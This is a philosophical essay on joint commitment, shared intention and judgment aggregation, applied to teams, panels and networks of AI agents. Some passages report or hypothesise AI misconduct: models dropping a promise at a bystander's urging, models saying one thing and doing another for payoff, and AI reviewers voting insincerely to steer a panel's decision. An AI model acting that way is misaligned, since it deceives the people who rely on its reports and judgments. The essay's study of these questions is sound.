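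Cha and Kim call "we" a necessary but insufficient sign that a writer is drawing a boundary around a group, and they don't conclude that the agents have a collective identity. On Gilbert's account, the word is even weaker evidence of a plural subject. Sue can speak for Jack because he has agreed with her about the weather, but an agent that writes "we agents deserve rights" can't commit thousands of others who never accepted the view. Strong claims also didn't attract more comments than other posts, so there is no sign that they prompted other agents to respond. If one coding agent wrote to another, "We agreed that you would add the check", the "we" would be better evidence, because a reader could look for the message in which they agreed.

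### Where a joint commitment could exist

The lead agent and subagents of a managed team don't normally have a joint commitment, because the lead can stop or reassign a subagent at any time without asking it. On Gilbert's account, the parties can let one of them decide for all, but only if they agree to this, and here the designer imposed the arrangement. Subagents that divide up work among themselves are better candidates. They can already propose and accept a plan, but to reliably behave like people who are jointly committed, they would also need a rule about who may cancel the plan and a way to check each other's work. Whether they would then be committed or only behave as if they were depends on what it takes to have a will.

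The agents on a basic voting panel make no joint commitment, because they never communicate and so can't tell one another they are ready to commit. Members of the human committee that chose Mario Rossi, by contrast, can be presumed to have accepted its voting rule when they joined. The panel's agents could first agree to accept the majority's decision, but the software would announce the same result without that agreement.

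The best candidates for joint commitment are small groups of agents in the open network. When a household's agent and a repair firm's agent settle on a price and a day, the householder and the firm can be jointly committed even if programs have no will of their own. The agents might also be parties to the commitment if they had lasting memories, refused to drop the deal when a better offer came along, and treated each other's complaints differently from a stranger's. But a network full of such pairs would be like the three friends who made their plans in private, because none of its agreements, however many there were, would commit the network as a whole.

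## Shared intention without a plural subject

On Gilbert's account, two AI agents can share an intention only if they can owe each other something, and it is hard to tell whether a program can. Michael Bratman thinks people can share an intention without owing each other anything. He tries to explain shared intentions in terms of the ordinary plans people make on their own.

### Two people paint a house

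Bratman (2022), in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, starts with someone who plans to visit a sister in Boston next month. The plan is partial, since the traveller can decide later how to get from the airport to the house. But it already gives the traveller a reason to look for a flight, and it rules out buying a ticket to Paris. Someone who intended to go but never worked out how to get there would be irrational. Bratman calls creatures that organise their lives through such plans planning agents, and notes that an agent can have goals without being a planning agent.

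Now suppose that Maya and Tom are going to paint a house. Adapted to their case, Bratman's conditions are:

1. Each intends that the two of them paint the house. "Paint" is neutral here and would also cover two people who just happened to be painting the same house. Otherwise the definition would assume the joint action it is meant to explain.
2. Each intends that this come about partly through the other's intention. Maya can't get what she intends by gripping Tom's wrist and moving his brush.
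3. Each intends that they do it by responding to each other and through subplans that fit together, meaning that both can carry them out. If Maya plans to paint the whole house green and Tom plans to paint it purple, they have to sort this out.
4. Each will keep the intention, other things being equal, if and only if the other does. The job may be too big for one person, or too dull, or they may have exchanged promises.
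5. All this is out in the open, so each can know it.

The shared intention must then lead to the painting through the same kind of responsiveness. If Maya falls behind on the north wall, Tom might move the ladder round to help. This requirement excludes an example from *Massively Shared Agency* (Shapiro, 2011), in which two singers come in at prearranged times by looking at their watches instead of listening to each other. They planned the duet together, but Bratman would call the singing itself "prepackaged cooperation".

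David Velleman has questioned whether Maya can intend that she and Tom both paint the house. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, to intend something is to settle it, and whether Tom paints is up to Tom. Bratman's answer relies on the fourth condition. If Maya knows that Tom will keep his intention as long as she keeps hers, she can be fairly confident that her intention will lead to their painting the house. Similarly, people can intend to sunbathe this afternoon because the forecast is good, even though they can't control the weather.

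Bratman claims only that his conditions are sufficient, so a pair that fails to meet one of them may still share an intention. Ludwig, in *Shared Agency in Modest Sociality*, thinks Bratman lists too many conditions. People in a desperate situation may have little confidence in one another and still act together if their plan succeeds. Ludwig also doubts that subplans have to fit in every detail. If two painters agree to start on opposite sides of a house and do half each, they still paint it together even if one starts further round than the other expects.

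It is hard to say how much people's plans can differ before they no longer share an intention. Ludwig imagines two gangsters, each under orders to kidnap the other and take him to New York. Each knows the other's plan, and the plans fit well enough to bring both men to the same deserted lot, where each expects to overpower the other, but they don't share an intention to go to New York.

### What Bratman can do without

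If Tom and Maya are painting a house together and Tom walks off halfway through, Maya may well feel wronged. Gilbert would explain this by their joint commitment. For Bratman, Tom is irrational if he still intends that they paint the house and knowingly acts against that intention. Whether he has also wronged Maya is a separate moral question, which might depend on whether he led her to rely on him.

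This lets Bratman explain a good deal with fewer assumptions. The players in a string quartet adjust to one another continuously because each intends that they play the piece together. They could play just as well if they all insisted that none of them owed the others anything. Bratman also doesn't have to claim that two people who carry out torture together have an obligation to each other. Gilbert replies that such partners do have obligations, though of a special kind. But if the quartet would play the same way without such obligations, they don't explain its playing.

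Shared intention is much easier to identify in AI agents if it doesn't require them to have obligations to each other. An engineer can check whether one agent adjusts its plans to another's, but has no comparable way to check whether it owes the other anything.

Bratman also explains shared intention without a group mind. He identifies a shared intention by what it does: it coordinates people's actions and plans, and gives them a framework for bargaining when they disagree. Shapiro reports that Bratman regards group minds as metaphysically extravagant and thinks individual intentions can fill this role. Maya intends that she and Tom paint the house, with subplans that fit together, so she would be inconsistent if she got in his way, and she has a reason to help him if he can't reach the gutter. The same is true of Tom. If their own intentions explain how they coordinate, there is no need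 to posit a third mind.

The argument is about small groups of this kind, so it doesn't rule out that some groups have minds. Butterfill (2025) points out that Bratman, in his 2014 book, even considers whether the same approach allows for what he calls "group agents".

### From philosophy to software

Computer scientists studied joint action because they wanted to know what team members should tell one another, and when. In *Teamwork*, Cohen and Levesque (1991) contrast a convoy, which is a team, with ordinary traffic, which is merely coordinated.

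Levesque, Cohen and Nunes had already worked out the formal details in *On Acting Together* (1990). In their example, one driver leads another until the follower knows the way home. Both intend this, each will do their part as long as the other does, and both know all this. These conditions are much like Bratman's fourth and fifth, though the paper was targeting other theorists' proposals.

When one driver follows another who knows the way, the arrangement can fail even if both are considerate. If the leader makes an unexpected turn, the follower may conclude that the leader is lost and make other plans. If the follower stops with engine trouble, the leader may assume that the follower now knows the way and drive on.

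The remedy is what Levesque and colleagues call a joint persistent goal. Two agents have a joint persistent goal *p*, held for a reason *q*, if three things are true:

- They mutually believe that *p* is not yet true.
- They mutually believe that each wants *p* to become true eventually.
- Until they mutually believe that *p* has come true, that it never will, or that *q* no longer holds, they mutually believe that each has *p* as at least a "weak goal".

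Mutual belief has the same layers as common knowledge, but it can be false. An agent with a weak goal may still be pursuing *p*, or it may have found out that *p* is already true, or never will be, and be trying to make that a mutual belief.

The weak goal is there because a sensible agent stops pursuing a goal that it believes is impossible. An agent working alone can stop once it discovers this, but a team can't act on a discovery that only one member has made. So the member who makes the discovery replaces its commitment to the goal with a commitment to tell the others. For example, if the leader realises on the road that they don't know where the follower lives, they have to tell the follower.

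| | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| The leader's goal | Gives up leading the follower home | Gives this up too, but now aims to make the failure known to both |
| What the leader does | Speeds off without a word | Pulls over and signals |
| What the follower does | Guesses what has happened and may guess wrong | Keeps following until the signal, since a mere suspicion is no reason to stop |
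| How it ends | The follower is stranded and doesn't know why | Both know that the plan has failed and can make another |

Levesque and colleagues call this arrangement a joint commitment, but unlike Gilbert's, theirs consists entirely of individual beliefs and goals, and the leader can give up an impossible goal without the follower's consent. They also assume that the agents can always communicate.

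Tambe's *Towards Flexible Teamwork* turned the theory into a working program called STEAM, with about 300 general rules for teamwork. Tambe had previously given simulated helicopter pilots a separate coordination plan for each situation the programmers foresaw. In exercises in 1995 and 1996, one simulated commander broke off an engagement and flew home alone, leaving its company at the battle position. On another mission, a scout crashed into a hillside, and the rest of the company waited indefinitely for its report.

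In STEAM, a pilot proposes a joint goal and the others must confirm it. From then on, a commander that decides the engagement is over must tell the others. This rule doesn't help with the crashed scout, which could not report anything. STEAM therefore also has the pilots monitor whether their teammates are still doing their parts, and reassign the role of any that fails. A reporting rule would also not be enough for language-model agents, which can crash or run out of time.

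### Whether a lead agent can supply the fit

STEAM's pilots have explicit records of their goals and plans, so it is fairly clear how the theory applies to them. Agents built on language models also often write out a plan and then work through it, which gives them something like Bratman's partial plans. It is less certain that those plans are stable, since some models in the office chats with AI assistants dropped a promise because a bystander told them to.

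In a managed team, the subplans may fit together perfectly because the lead agent wrote them. The subagents researching reactor licensing in Canada and France don't duplicate each other's work, but neither subagent did anything to make the plans fit together.

Shapiro argues that people's plans can fit together because someone is in charge. He imagines friends who sail from New York to Nova Scotia and appoint a captain because they coordinated badly on their last trip. If the captain decides to stop in Maine, the crew adopt this as their own plan and revise any plans that conflict with it. An order is a quick way to make plans fit, so the friends are still acting together. Shapiro has to drop the requirement that they all respond to one another as they act, since the crew may respond only to the captain.

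However, the friends already intended to make the trip together. Shapiro contrasts them with two hired painters, Baker and Charlie. The owner offers each of them $1,000 to follow instructions, then tells Baker to scrape off the old paint and Charlie to put on the new. Halfway through, Charlie says he is quitting, and Baker says he doesn't care because he will be paid anyway. Baker evidently never intended that they paint the house. Shapiro thinks that if Charlie changes his mind and finishes, they will still have painted it together, and intentionally. He concludes that Bratman's conditions are too strict for large organisations, which are bound to include people like Baker.

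A subagent that knows only its own brief is even further than Baker from sharing an intention the way Maya and Tom do. Baker at least knows about Charlie and the house, but the subagent can't intend that the team compare several countries if nobody has told it about the comparison. So the managed team lacks a shared intention because its subagents have no intention about the whole task, not because the lead wrote the subplans.

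When each participant intends only their own part, necessary work can be left undone. Shapiro describes a couple making dinner, where one intends only to make a side dish and the other only to bake a dessert, so neither is under any pressure to cook the main course. Similarly, if the lead agent forgets to ask how each country treats foreign reactor designs, no subagent has a reason to notice the gap.

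The lead could instead show every subagent the whole plan and ask them to watch for gaps. To test whether the subagents had adopted the common aim, a researcher could tell the Canada subagent that the France subagent had failed, and see whether it offered to take over. The researcher should also tell the Canada subagent about a failure in an unrelated team, because a model that offers to help with everything shows no particular commitment to this task.

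The pairs of coding agents that divided a program between them come closer to Bratman's painters, since they worked out for themselves how their plans would fit together. The plans often still didn't fit, but as Ludwig's painters show, people can act together despite some mismatch. One agent's failure to add a check it had promised was more serious, because its partner's work depended on that check.

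### Less demanding accounts of joint action

Bratman's conditions are demanding because each participant must have intentions about the other's intentions. Small children seem to do things together without such a full understanding of other minds. Strasser's *Can Artificial Systems Be Part of a Collective Action?* makes a similar case for machines, arguing that partners must be able to anticipate each other's behaviour and coordinate, but may not need to represent each other's mental states. Being directed at a goal and having certain social and cognitive abilities may be enough.

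Strasser and Wilby's *The AI-Stance* proposes an asymmetric kind of joint action between people and machines, in which the two partners meet different conditions. The machine may choose means so well that the person defers to it completely, but a designer or user has to supply the goal. Strasser and Schwitzgebel's *Quasi-Sociality* similarly suggests that some interactions with AI may lie between tool use and proper social interaction.

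It isn't clear how far this applies to teams of only AI agents, a question Strasser and Wilby leave to future research. Their case rests partly on the human partner's sense of acting with someone, and that evidence is missing when both partners are programs. Such a team also has no human member to set its goal. That may not matter much, because a musician who didn't choose the music can still intend that the orchestra play it well. The agents that searched DNA databases even opened new tasks as they went, but always to pursue the aim Anthropic's scientists had set.

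A bigger worry is that the minimal conditions count too many systems as acting together. Two warehouse robots that predict each other's movements to avoid a collision have goals, anticipate and coordinate, but they are no more acting together than drivers at a crossroads. Strasser and Wilby could exclude the robots, because they describe partners as contributing different means to one shared outcome. But an assembly line of simple machines also fits that description, as does nearly every managed team, however little its subagents know of one another. If joint action requires no more than this, we can't infer from a team's acting together that its members will cover for one another or report a failure, which is much of why we want to know whether it is acting together.

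Another option is to keep Bratman's conditions but allow simpler minds to meet them. Bratman allows that the more complicated parts of people's intentions may be only implicit, and show up in a readiness to support each other's roles. Kaufmann (2026), in *Evolutionarily primitive social entities*, argues that chimpanzees who hunt in groups in the Taï Forest have individual intentions with subplans that fit together, even though they have no language. Critics think the chimpanzees merely coordinate, and Kaufmann accepts that how far the hunts depend on intentional collaboration is very controversial. The same dispute could arise over AI agents, but researchers have an advantage there because they can rerun a team with one member's behaviour changed.

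### Why acting together doesn't make a group agent

List believes in group agents because we sometimes can't explain what a group does without treating it as an agent. If Bratman is right, Maya's and Tom's intentions are enough to explain how the house gets painted. So the better his account fits a group, the weaker the case for calling that group an agent. Maya and Tom, like the rescuers on the beach, have also settled very little beyond their current task.

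The example of the student who did rocket research without caring about the space race suggests that a group agent's members do not all need to share an intention.

A helicopter company running STEAM is a harder case. Cohen and Levesque say that a convoy appears to act more like a single agent with its own beliefs and goals, and the helicopter company fits that description better than the convoy. Its pilots keep a record of the team's beliefs and goals, and they reorganise when they lose a scout, which is the kind of flexibility Pettit looks for. But each pilot has its own copy of the record, and the rules inside each pilot seem to explain everything the company does. The company may therefore meet all of List's requirements for an agent without our needing to mention a group agent to explain its behaviour.

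A typical managed team doesn't meet Bratman's conditions for shared intention, though its subagents may act together in Strasser's minimal sense. If the subagents knew the whole task and adjusted to one another, they might share an intention, but that alone wouldn't make the team a group agent.

Each agent on a basic voting panel judges the whole case alone, so the agents have no separate parts to fit together. They are like Ludwig's singers who have all chosen the national anthem for the same audition. But agents can act jointly without communicating, as Ludwig's saboteurs do when they are instructed not to contact one another. If the panel's agents knew about each other and each aimed at a sound verdict from the panel, they might also act jointly. Whether the panel is a group agent may depend more on the rule that combines their votes, which Bratman's account doesn't cover.

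In the open network, agents with conflicting interests can still act jointly. Two chess players can share an intention to play chess although each is trying to win. A household's agent and a repair firm's agent could likewise share an intention to reach a deal while they haggle over the price, and later an intention to get the boiler mended on Thursday, provided their plans are stable enough. But the shared intention ends once the boiler works, and the other agents on the platform never shared it.

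## Group beliefs and goals formed by combining members' judgments

Maya's and Tom's own intentions may be enough to explain how they paint a house, but List thinks that this kind of explanation fails for some organised groups. His argument for group agents, slightly shortened, has two premises and a conclusion:

1. We can't make sense of what certain organised groups do without describing them as agents.
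2. If we can't explain something's behaviour without ascribing a property to it, we have a provisional reason to believe it has that property.
3. So we have a provisional reason to believe that these groups are agents.

Most of the dispute is about the first premise. *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (Pettit 2003) quotes the philosopher Anthony Quinton, who thought that talk of a group's beliefs is only a metaphor. On his view, saying that the working class is determined to resist a law just means that all or most workers are. If Quinton is right, we can find out what a group thinks by counting how many members hold each opinion, and we never need to refer to the group itself to explain anything. But taking the majority's opinion on each question sometimes produces a set of opinions that no sensible agent could hold.

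### Three reviewers and a patch

Suppose a software company has three AI agents review a patch, a small change to its program. Each judges whether the patch is correct and whether the tests are adequate. All three accept that the company should ship the patch if and only if both are true.

| | The patch is correct | The tests are adequate | Ship it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
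| Reviewer 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each reviewer is consistent, but majorities hold that the patch is correct, that the tests are adequate and that the company shouldn't ship it. This can happen whenever each premise has majority support but the members who accept all the premises are a minority. Here only Reviewer 1 accepts both premises.

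The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager noticed the problem in courts and called it the doctrinal paradox. Three judges might have to decide whether there was a valid contract and whether the defendant broke it, and they might vote just as the reviewers do. *Judgment Aggregation* (Mongin 2018) traces how Pettit extended the paradox to other groups and how he and List then turned it into a theorem, the first of many. Pettit calls the general problem the discursive dilemma, because any group that gives reasons for its decisions can run into it.

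### Why no voting rule escapes

One might hope to solve the problem with a better voting rule. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no rule can meet four conditions that look reasonable individually. An aggregation rule takes every member's judgments and returns a set of judgments for the group. The conditions are:

- **Universal domain:** the rule works for every possible combination of members' judgments, as long as each member's own judgments are complete and consistent.
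- **Collective rationality:** the group's judgments are also complete and consistent. Complete means that, for every proposition at issue, the group accepts either the proposition or its negation.
- **Anonymity:** all members count equally, so it makes no difference which member holds which judgments.
- **Systematicity:** the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on what members think of that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

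The reviewers' votes show why the conditions clash. Under anonymity and systematicity, only the number of votes for a proposition matters, and the same number must have the same effect for every proposition. If two votes out of three are enough for the group to accept a proposition, it accepts that the patch is correct, that the tests are adequate and that the company shouldn't ship, which is a contradiction.

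Now suppose two votes are not enough. The group can't accept that the patch is correct, so to be complete it must accept that the patch is incorrect. Only Reviewer 3 thinks so, which means a single vote is enough. But "ship it" also has a single vote, so the group must accept that too, even though it has judged the patch incorrect. Universal domain requires the rule to handle this pattern of votes.

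A group therefore has to give up at least one condition. It could give up universal domain if its members' opinions always varied along a single scale. For example, if the reviewers differed only in how strict they were, the majority would always agree with the middle reviewer, whose judgments are consistent. List and Pettit don't expect this pattern among people, even on expert panels.

The group could also give up completeness and form no view unless its members agree. If it required unanimity, the panel of three reviewers would have no view on anything in the table. A lower threshold might not help. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026) describes discussions among AI agents that end when 50%, 66% or all of the agents agree. With three reviewers, two votes would pass the 66% threshold, and the panel would contradict itself as before.

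A group that gives up anonymity can adopt one member's judgments whatever the others think. The results are always consistent because that member's judgments are, but this makes the member a dictator. List and Pettit prefer to give up systematicity.

### A conclusion that every member rejects

The best-known way to do this is the premise-based rule. The group votes only on the premises and then accepts whatever follows from the results. Under this rule, the three reviewers ship the patch, although two of them think it shouldn't ship.

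With three premises, the premise-based rule can lead a group to accept a conclusion that every member rejects. In Pettit's example, the three workers who own a company consider giving up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the protection would work and they can bear the loss of pay. One worker doubts that the danger is serious, another that the protection would work and the third that they can bear the loss, so each opposes the sacrifice. But two of the three accept each premise, so the group accepts the sacrifice.

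This is a serious problem for Quinton. "The workers favour the pay sacrifice" can't be short for "most workers favour it", because none of them does. The result still depends entirely on the workers' judgments and the rule, and it would change if enough workers changed their minds about a premise. List calls this dependence "holistic", because the group's view on the pay sacrifice depends on what members think about other things.

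If the same three workers had voted directly on the pay sacrifice, the group would have rejected it unanimously. Two groups whose members make the same judgments can therefore hold opposite views if they combine those judgments by different rules.

The premise-based rule may still be unwise. Two of the three AI reviewers found a reason not to ship the patch, and a cautious company would probably want to know that before shipping it. The theorem gives conditions for a group to have consistent views, but it doesn't determine which consistent views the group should have.

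### Why the group needs a record

A group that never votes on premises can still contradict itself over time. Pettit imagines a political party that decides by majority in March not to raise taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it considers whether to spend more on everything else. One member would pay for more defence by cutting other spending, another would cut defence to pay for more spending elsewhere, and a third would raise taxes and spend more on both. Each member's position is consistent, but majority voting would commit the party to spending more on both without raising taxes.

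If the party adopts all three policies, it becomes a laughing stock. It could withdraw an earlier promise now and then, but nobody would take it seriously if it did so every time. Pettit concludes that a group with a lasting purpose must usually decide new questions by its past judgments, even when most members now disagree, a practice he calls "collectivising reason".

The problem seems particularly relevant to AI panels because they can judge thousands of cases one at a time. Suppose a panel rules on Monday that any change to the payment system needs a load test. On Wednesday it approves a payment change that hasn't had one. If the agents start every session with an empty context, none of them can notice the conflict. A stored list of rulings would help only if the panel's procedure required the agents, or the software that combines their votes, to take it into account.

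### How to recognise a pretender

Pettit thinks a group that collectivises reason can have the marks of an agent. It forms judgments and intentions, acts on them, revises them when the evidence changes, and keeps enough of them over time for others to rely on. He then asks whether a group could do all this and still not really be an agent.

One possible reason to doubt that a group is an agent is that something else may control it, either remotely or by having rigged its responses in advance. Pettit quickly dismisses this doubt for human groups, because their judgments come from their own internal workings. The doubt is harder to dismiss for AI panels, since a developer may have chosen the members, the questions, the rule and the goal. But a company's founders also write its constitution, and they don't thereby make all its later decisions. The developer is better described as controlling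 the panel if they can pick which votes to count after seeing them, or have scripted the verdicts.

A related puzzle is how a group agent begins. Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, points out that, for Pettit, a collection of people becomes an agent by undertaking to reason as a group, yet it seems only an agent could do that. The puzzle is easy to solve for an AI panel, because a developer can install the procedure for combining judgments. But the developer's role is also a reason to check closely that the developer isn't making the panel's decisions.

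Another doubt is whether the group's judgments are about anything. Pettit replies that the judgments get their meaning from the words members use. If Keshet is right that nothing a language model produces means anything to the model, the members of an AI panel have no meaning to pass on, so Keshet's objection applies to the panel as well.

In *Five elements of group agency*, Pettit also requires a group agent to have a voice that its members authorise, and the capacity to make commitments. The group has to construct this voice carefully because, as the discursive dilemma shows, simply reporting the majority view on each question will sometimes produce contradictions. A panel's published rulings could serve as its voice, but they would be of little use to others if the panel didn't act on them or if an operator quietly rewrote them.

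### Panels that rarely disagree

Members can reject a view that their group accepts only if they disagree with one another. Five copies of one model that read the same insurance claim under the same instructions will often vote alike. Every member then holds the panel's view, so ascribing it to the panel as well adds nothing. In effect, this avoids the theorem by relaxing universal domain, because the patterns of votes that would make the panel's judgments inconsistent hardly ever occur.

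Using different models helps less than one might expect. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine AI judges from seven model families had to decide how pairs of sentences were logically related. The judges tended to make the same mistakes, so their nine votes carried about as much information as two independent ones. The panel did not do meaningfully better than its best single judge, and no way of weighting the votes could supply the missing information.

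Discussion may make the agents' views even more alike. In the experiments in *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), agents began with different evidence and opinions, but the majority view after discussion usually matched the answer the underlying model gave when asked directly. The groups also lost track of facts during discussion. On cases that the model got right when it had all the evidence, the group's final judgment was wrong 19.2% of the time. The lost evidence explains why the group's answer differed from the single model's in those cases, without any need for a group agent.

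*The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google reached better collective judgments when they talked before answering than when a rule combined their separate answers. The effect depended on using models from different families. This supports letting the models on a panel talk first, but it is weaker evidence for a group agent. The individual models' judgments also improved, which could explain why the group's did.

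A group view can still form when members' votes are correlated. In the example, it took only one disagreement among the reviewers about each premise. Reviewers who investigate different parts of a program, or run different tests, can easily disagree in this way even if they are copies of one model.

### When one agent has the last word

In a managed team, the lead agent writes the conclusion even when the subagents disagree. If the team's view is always the lead's view, the lead is a dictator in the theorem's sense. This is true even if the lead reads every report and often changes its mind, because the subagents can persuade it but can't outvote it. The same applies to a "judge" protocol in *Decision Protocols*, in which a new agent reads all the answers and then writes the final one.

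A lead agent that counts its subagents' votes under a fixed rule can announce a conclusion that it would have rejected on its own judgment. Language models seem able to apply such a rule if someone tells them which one to use. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026) reports an experiment in which models recommended one option to a group of people who wanted different things. The possible rules included adding up everyone's scores and protecting the person who would be least satisfied. When the prompt specified a rule, every model picked the correct option under that rule in every trial.

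When the researchers let the models choose the rule, the results were much less orderly. Claude and Qwen moved towards the option with the highest total score. GPT moved away from it in one experiment and changed little in another. The outcomes also changed when the researchers reran the same preferences or presented them differently. A team whose lead combines goals in this way may want different things on different days even though no member has changed its mind, so there is little basis for ascribing goals to the team.

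### The panel that comes closest

A better candidate for a group agent would be a panel of reviewers that investigate patches separately and vote on each premise. A fixed rule would combine the votes and check the result against a record of past rulings. The panel would also need the power to act on its conclusions, for example by releasing or blocking a patch.

To count as an agent, the panel would also need some flexibility. A panel that only approves or rejects patches pursues a goal in roughly the way a sieve does. Suppose instead that it blocks a patch because the tests are inadequate, orders more tests, and looks for another way to check the code when the testing system breaks down. It would then have representations of the patch, a goal of releasing sound software, and several ways to pursue that goal. It could also keep to its earlier rulings as its members changed. Such a panel looks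 a good deal like an agent, and it could make some judgments that most of its members reject.

### Whether the theorem shows that groups have minds of their own

Even this panel might not support List's first premise. Alexander and Morley (2021), in *Accounting for groups*, argue that List and Pettit have not shown that such groups are irreducible. A group is irreducible if we can't explain what it does by looking at its members.

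They begin with the four conditions, which they think describe neither real groups in general nor how groups ought to behave. Firms and churches, for instance, don't give everyone an equal say. They use evidence on how an international regulatory board reaches its judgments to show that a group can violate each condition in ways easily explained by what its members did.

Their more important objection is that the failure of systematicity doesn't imply irreducibility. If a group's view on a proposition doesn't depend only on members' views of that proposition, it may also depend on their views of other propositions, and those are still facts about the members. For example, anyone who knows the rule and how the three reviewers voted on the premises can explain why the panel shipped the patch. For an AI panel, this information is probably in a log file.

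I think this objection succeeds against any attempt to get group agents from the theorem alone. 

List can make the more modest claim that the theorem allows for group agents, by refuting Quinton's simple method of counting heads, without proving that there are any. Whether we need to ascribe agency to a group depends on how it behaves over a long period. If the panel has replaced all its reviewers twice, its record and its goal may predict how it will treat a patch next month much better than anything we know about the current reviewers. Alexander and Morley would reply that "irreducible" has not usually meant a practical limit on what we can find out. They are right about the word, but List needs only a reason to ascribe agency, and good predictions that we can't get in another way seem to provide one.

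### Whether a group has to be rational

Flanagan (2017), in *What do aggregation results really reveal about group agency?*, accepts the theorem but draws the opposite conclusion from List and Pettit. He reads it as showing that the group intentions we talk about can't all be both rational and determined by a rule such as majority voting. List and Pettit keep the claim that group intentions are rational and conclude that some of them aren't determined by any rule. Flanagan thinks this assumes, without saying so, that we could recognise an intention that no rule determines.

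He denies that we could. People can tell us what they intend, so we don't need to know what in their brains produced the intention. A group can't tell us anything until we have a rule for what counts as the group speaking, such as "the board intends whatever most directors vote for". So group intentions always follow rules, but they aren't always rational.

The argument fits AI panels very well, because what a panel "thinks" is normally whatever its software outputs. But Flanagan's claim that we can identify a group's intentions only through a rule is too strong, because we often attribute goals without being told what they are. We can learn a bee colony's goals by changing its circumstances and watching what it does, and we could study an AI panel in the same way.

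Flanagan also doubts that consistency is enough to make a group rational. The premise-based rule removes contradictions without anybody considering whether a premise or the conclusion is more likely to be wrong. List and Pettit describe an alternative, the straw-vote procedure, in which members who discover a contradiction vote on which judgment to revise. Courts don't hold such votes, as Flanagan points out, but programs could do so in seconds. The three reviewers could vote on whether to withdraw their approval of the patch, withdraw their approval of the tests, or ship.

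That vote can also fail. One reviewer might rank withdrawing approval of the patch first, then withdrawing approval of the tests, then shipping. Another might put the tests first, then shipping, then the patch, and the third might put shipping first, then the patch, then the tests. A majority would then prefer withdrawing approval of the patch to withdrawing approval of the tests, the tests to shipping, and shipping to the patch, so the panel would need another rule to break the cycle. When the procedure works, however, Flanagan's own reasoning suggests that the result is both rational and determined by a rule. The panel would behave like a reasonable agent, and its members' votes would still explain what it did.

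### Members with plans of their own

Moen (2023), in *Groups as fictional agents*, argues that we can't assume members will report what they think, as the reviewers have so far. Suppose Reviewer 2 knows about the premise-based rule and cares mainly about stopping the release. It believes the patch is correct, but if it votes that the patch is incorrect, the majority on that premise disappears and the panel blocks the release. The panel's judgments are consistent, but to understand them we have to know what Reviewer 2 wanted.

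Misreporting can also make a group's beliefs less accurate. Suppose the reviewers also vote on whether the company has the right to use the code, and all three believe it does. Reviewers 2 and 3 might vote "no" on every premise to be sure of stopping the release. The panel would then deny something that every member believes. This resembles the workers' pay sacrifice, except that here the group differs from its members because two of them voted tactically, not because of how the group reasons.

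Whoever sets the agenda can have even more control. The group's answer is no if the developer asks the reviewers only whether to ship, but yes if the developer asks about correctness and testing and applies the premise-based rule. *Collective agency and positive political theory* similarly argues that in human groups, the procedure determines which of several possible majorities decides. Moen concludes that individuals control what groups decide and that only individuals are real agents. On Moen's view, group agency is at most a useful fiction, because talking about what a state or company wants can help us predict events.

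The argument about tactics shows that some groups that look like agents are not, but it doesn't show this about groups whose members vote sincerely. Moen replies that manipulation is nearly always possible, so we always have to consider members' motives. But when we do, we may find no manipulation. Moen's appeal to parsimony, the principle that we shouldn't ascribe more minds than we need, is harder to answer. It applies to sincere members too, since their votes and the rule would still explain each decision. The best response is again that the group's goals and record may explain a long run of decisions better than the members' votes and the rule do.

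### Whether AI members vote strategically

A reviewer with the instruction "never let a faulty patch through" has a reason to misreport its judgment, while a program that only reports whether tests are adequate may have none. Language models can act differently from what they say when doing so raises their payoff, as they did in some of the games with announced moves. But there is little direct evidence on whether they misreport their judgments to steer a vote.

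*Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a model is given a ranking of the options, everyone else's ballots and the voting rule. A separate program then tries every ballot the model could cast to see whether a dishonest one would get it a better result. This distinguishes a model that votes honestly from one that tries to gain by voting dishonestly but miscalculates. The full design has 600 elections and would produce 9,600 responses from four models under four kinds of prompt, but the paper reports only baselines and no results for the models.

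The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that if at least three options can win, any voting rule that involves neither chance nor a dictator will sometimes reward a dishonest ballot. It doesn't show that voters will notice when a dishonest ballot would help them. Noticing is easier in the study by Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues than it would be on most panels, because their voters see all the other ballots.

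In a simpler test, a developer could tell only some copies of Reviewer 2 that votes on the premises decide the release. If those copies were more likely than the others to call the same patch incorrect, they would probably be voting strategically. The developer could also make manipulation harder by giving each premise to different agents and not telling them what the others were judging. List and Pettit allow for this kind of division of labour, which gives up anonymity as well as systematicity.

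### When the answers are numbers

Groups often have to estimate quantities as well as answer yes-or-no questions. In *Collective Intelligence through Aggregation* (2026), Franz Dietrich and List study when a group's judgments in such cases are consistent, hard to manipulate and likely to be true. They prove new theorems about all three aims and conclude that taking the median, the middle value, works reasonably well, though not perfectly.

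*How groups make good decisions* (2026), an article from List's university, LMU, illustrates the median with a contest that the statistician Francis Galton described in 1907. Almost 800 visitors to an agricultural fair guessed the weight of an ox. Their guesses varied widely, but the median was surprisingly close to the true weight. The median has a practical advantage over the average, because a member who wants a higher result can't get it by naming an absurdly high figure.

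But medians can contradict one another. Suppose three agents estimate how many days a project will need:

| | Coding | Testing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Agent 2 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Agent 3 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Median | 4 | 4 | 6 |

The group's figures don't add up, even though each agent's do. One solution that Dietrich and List discuss is to apply the premise-based rule to numbers, combining the judgments on the key questions first and inferring the rest. The group would estimate four days for coding and four for testing, and conclude that the project needs eight.

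Galton's result also depended on conditions that AI panels often fail to meet. The median becomes more reliable as a group grows if members are competent and their errors are independent. List warns that real groups often rely on similar information or influence one another. When nine AI judges are worth about two independent votes, adding a tenth is unlikely to help much. Accuracy also doesn't determine whether a group is an agent. The fair visitors' collective estimate was very accurate, but they had no common goal and did nothing with the estimate.

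### Software that runs on a group

List suggests we can think of group agents as a special case of artificial intelligence. A human agent's hardware is biological and a robot's is electronic, while a company's is social, made up of people who follow its procedures. The logician Rohit Parikh coined the term "social software" for procedures such as voting systems, which process information much as a program does.

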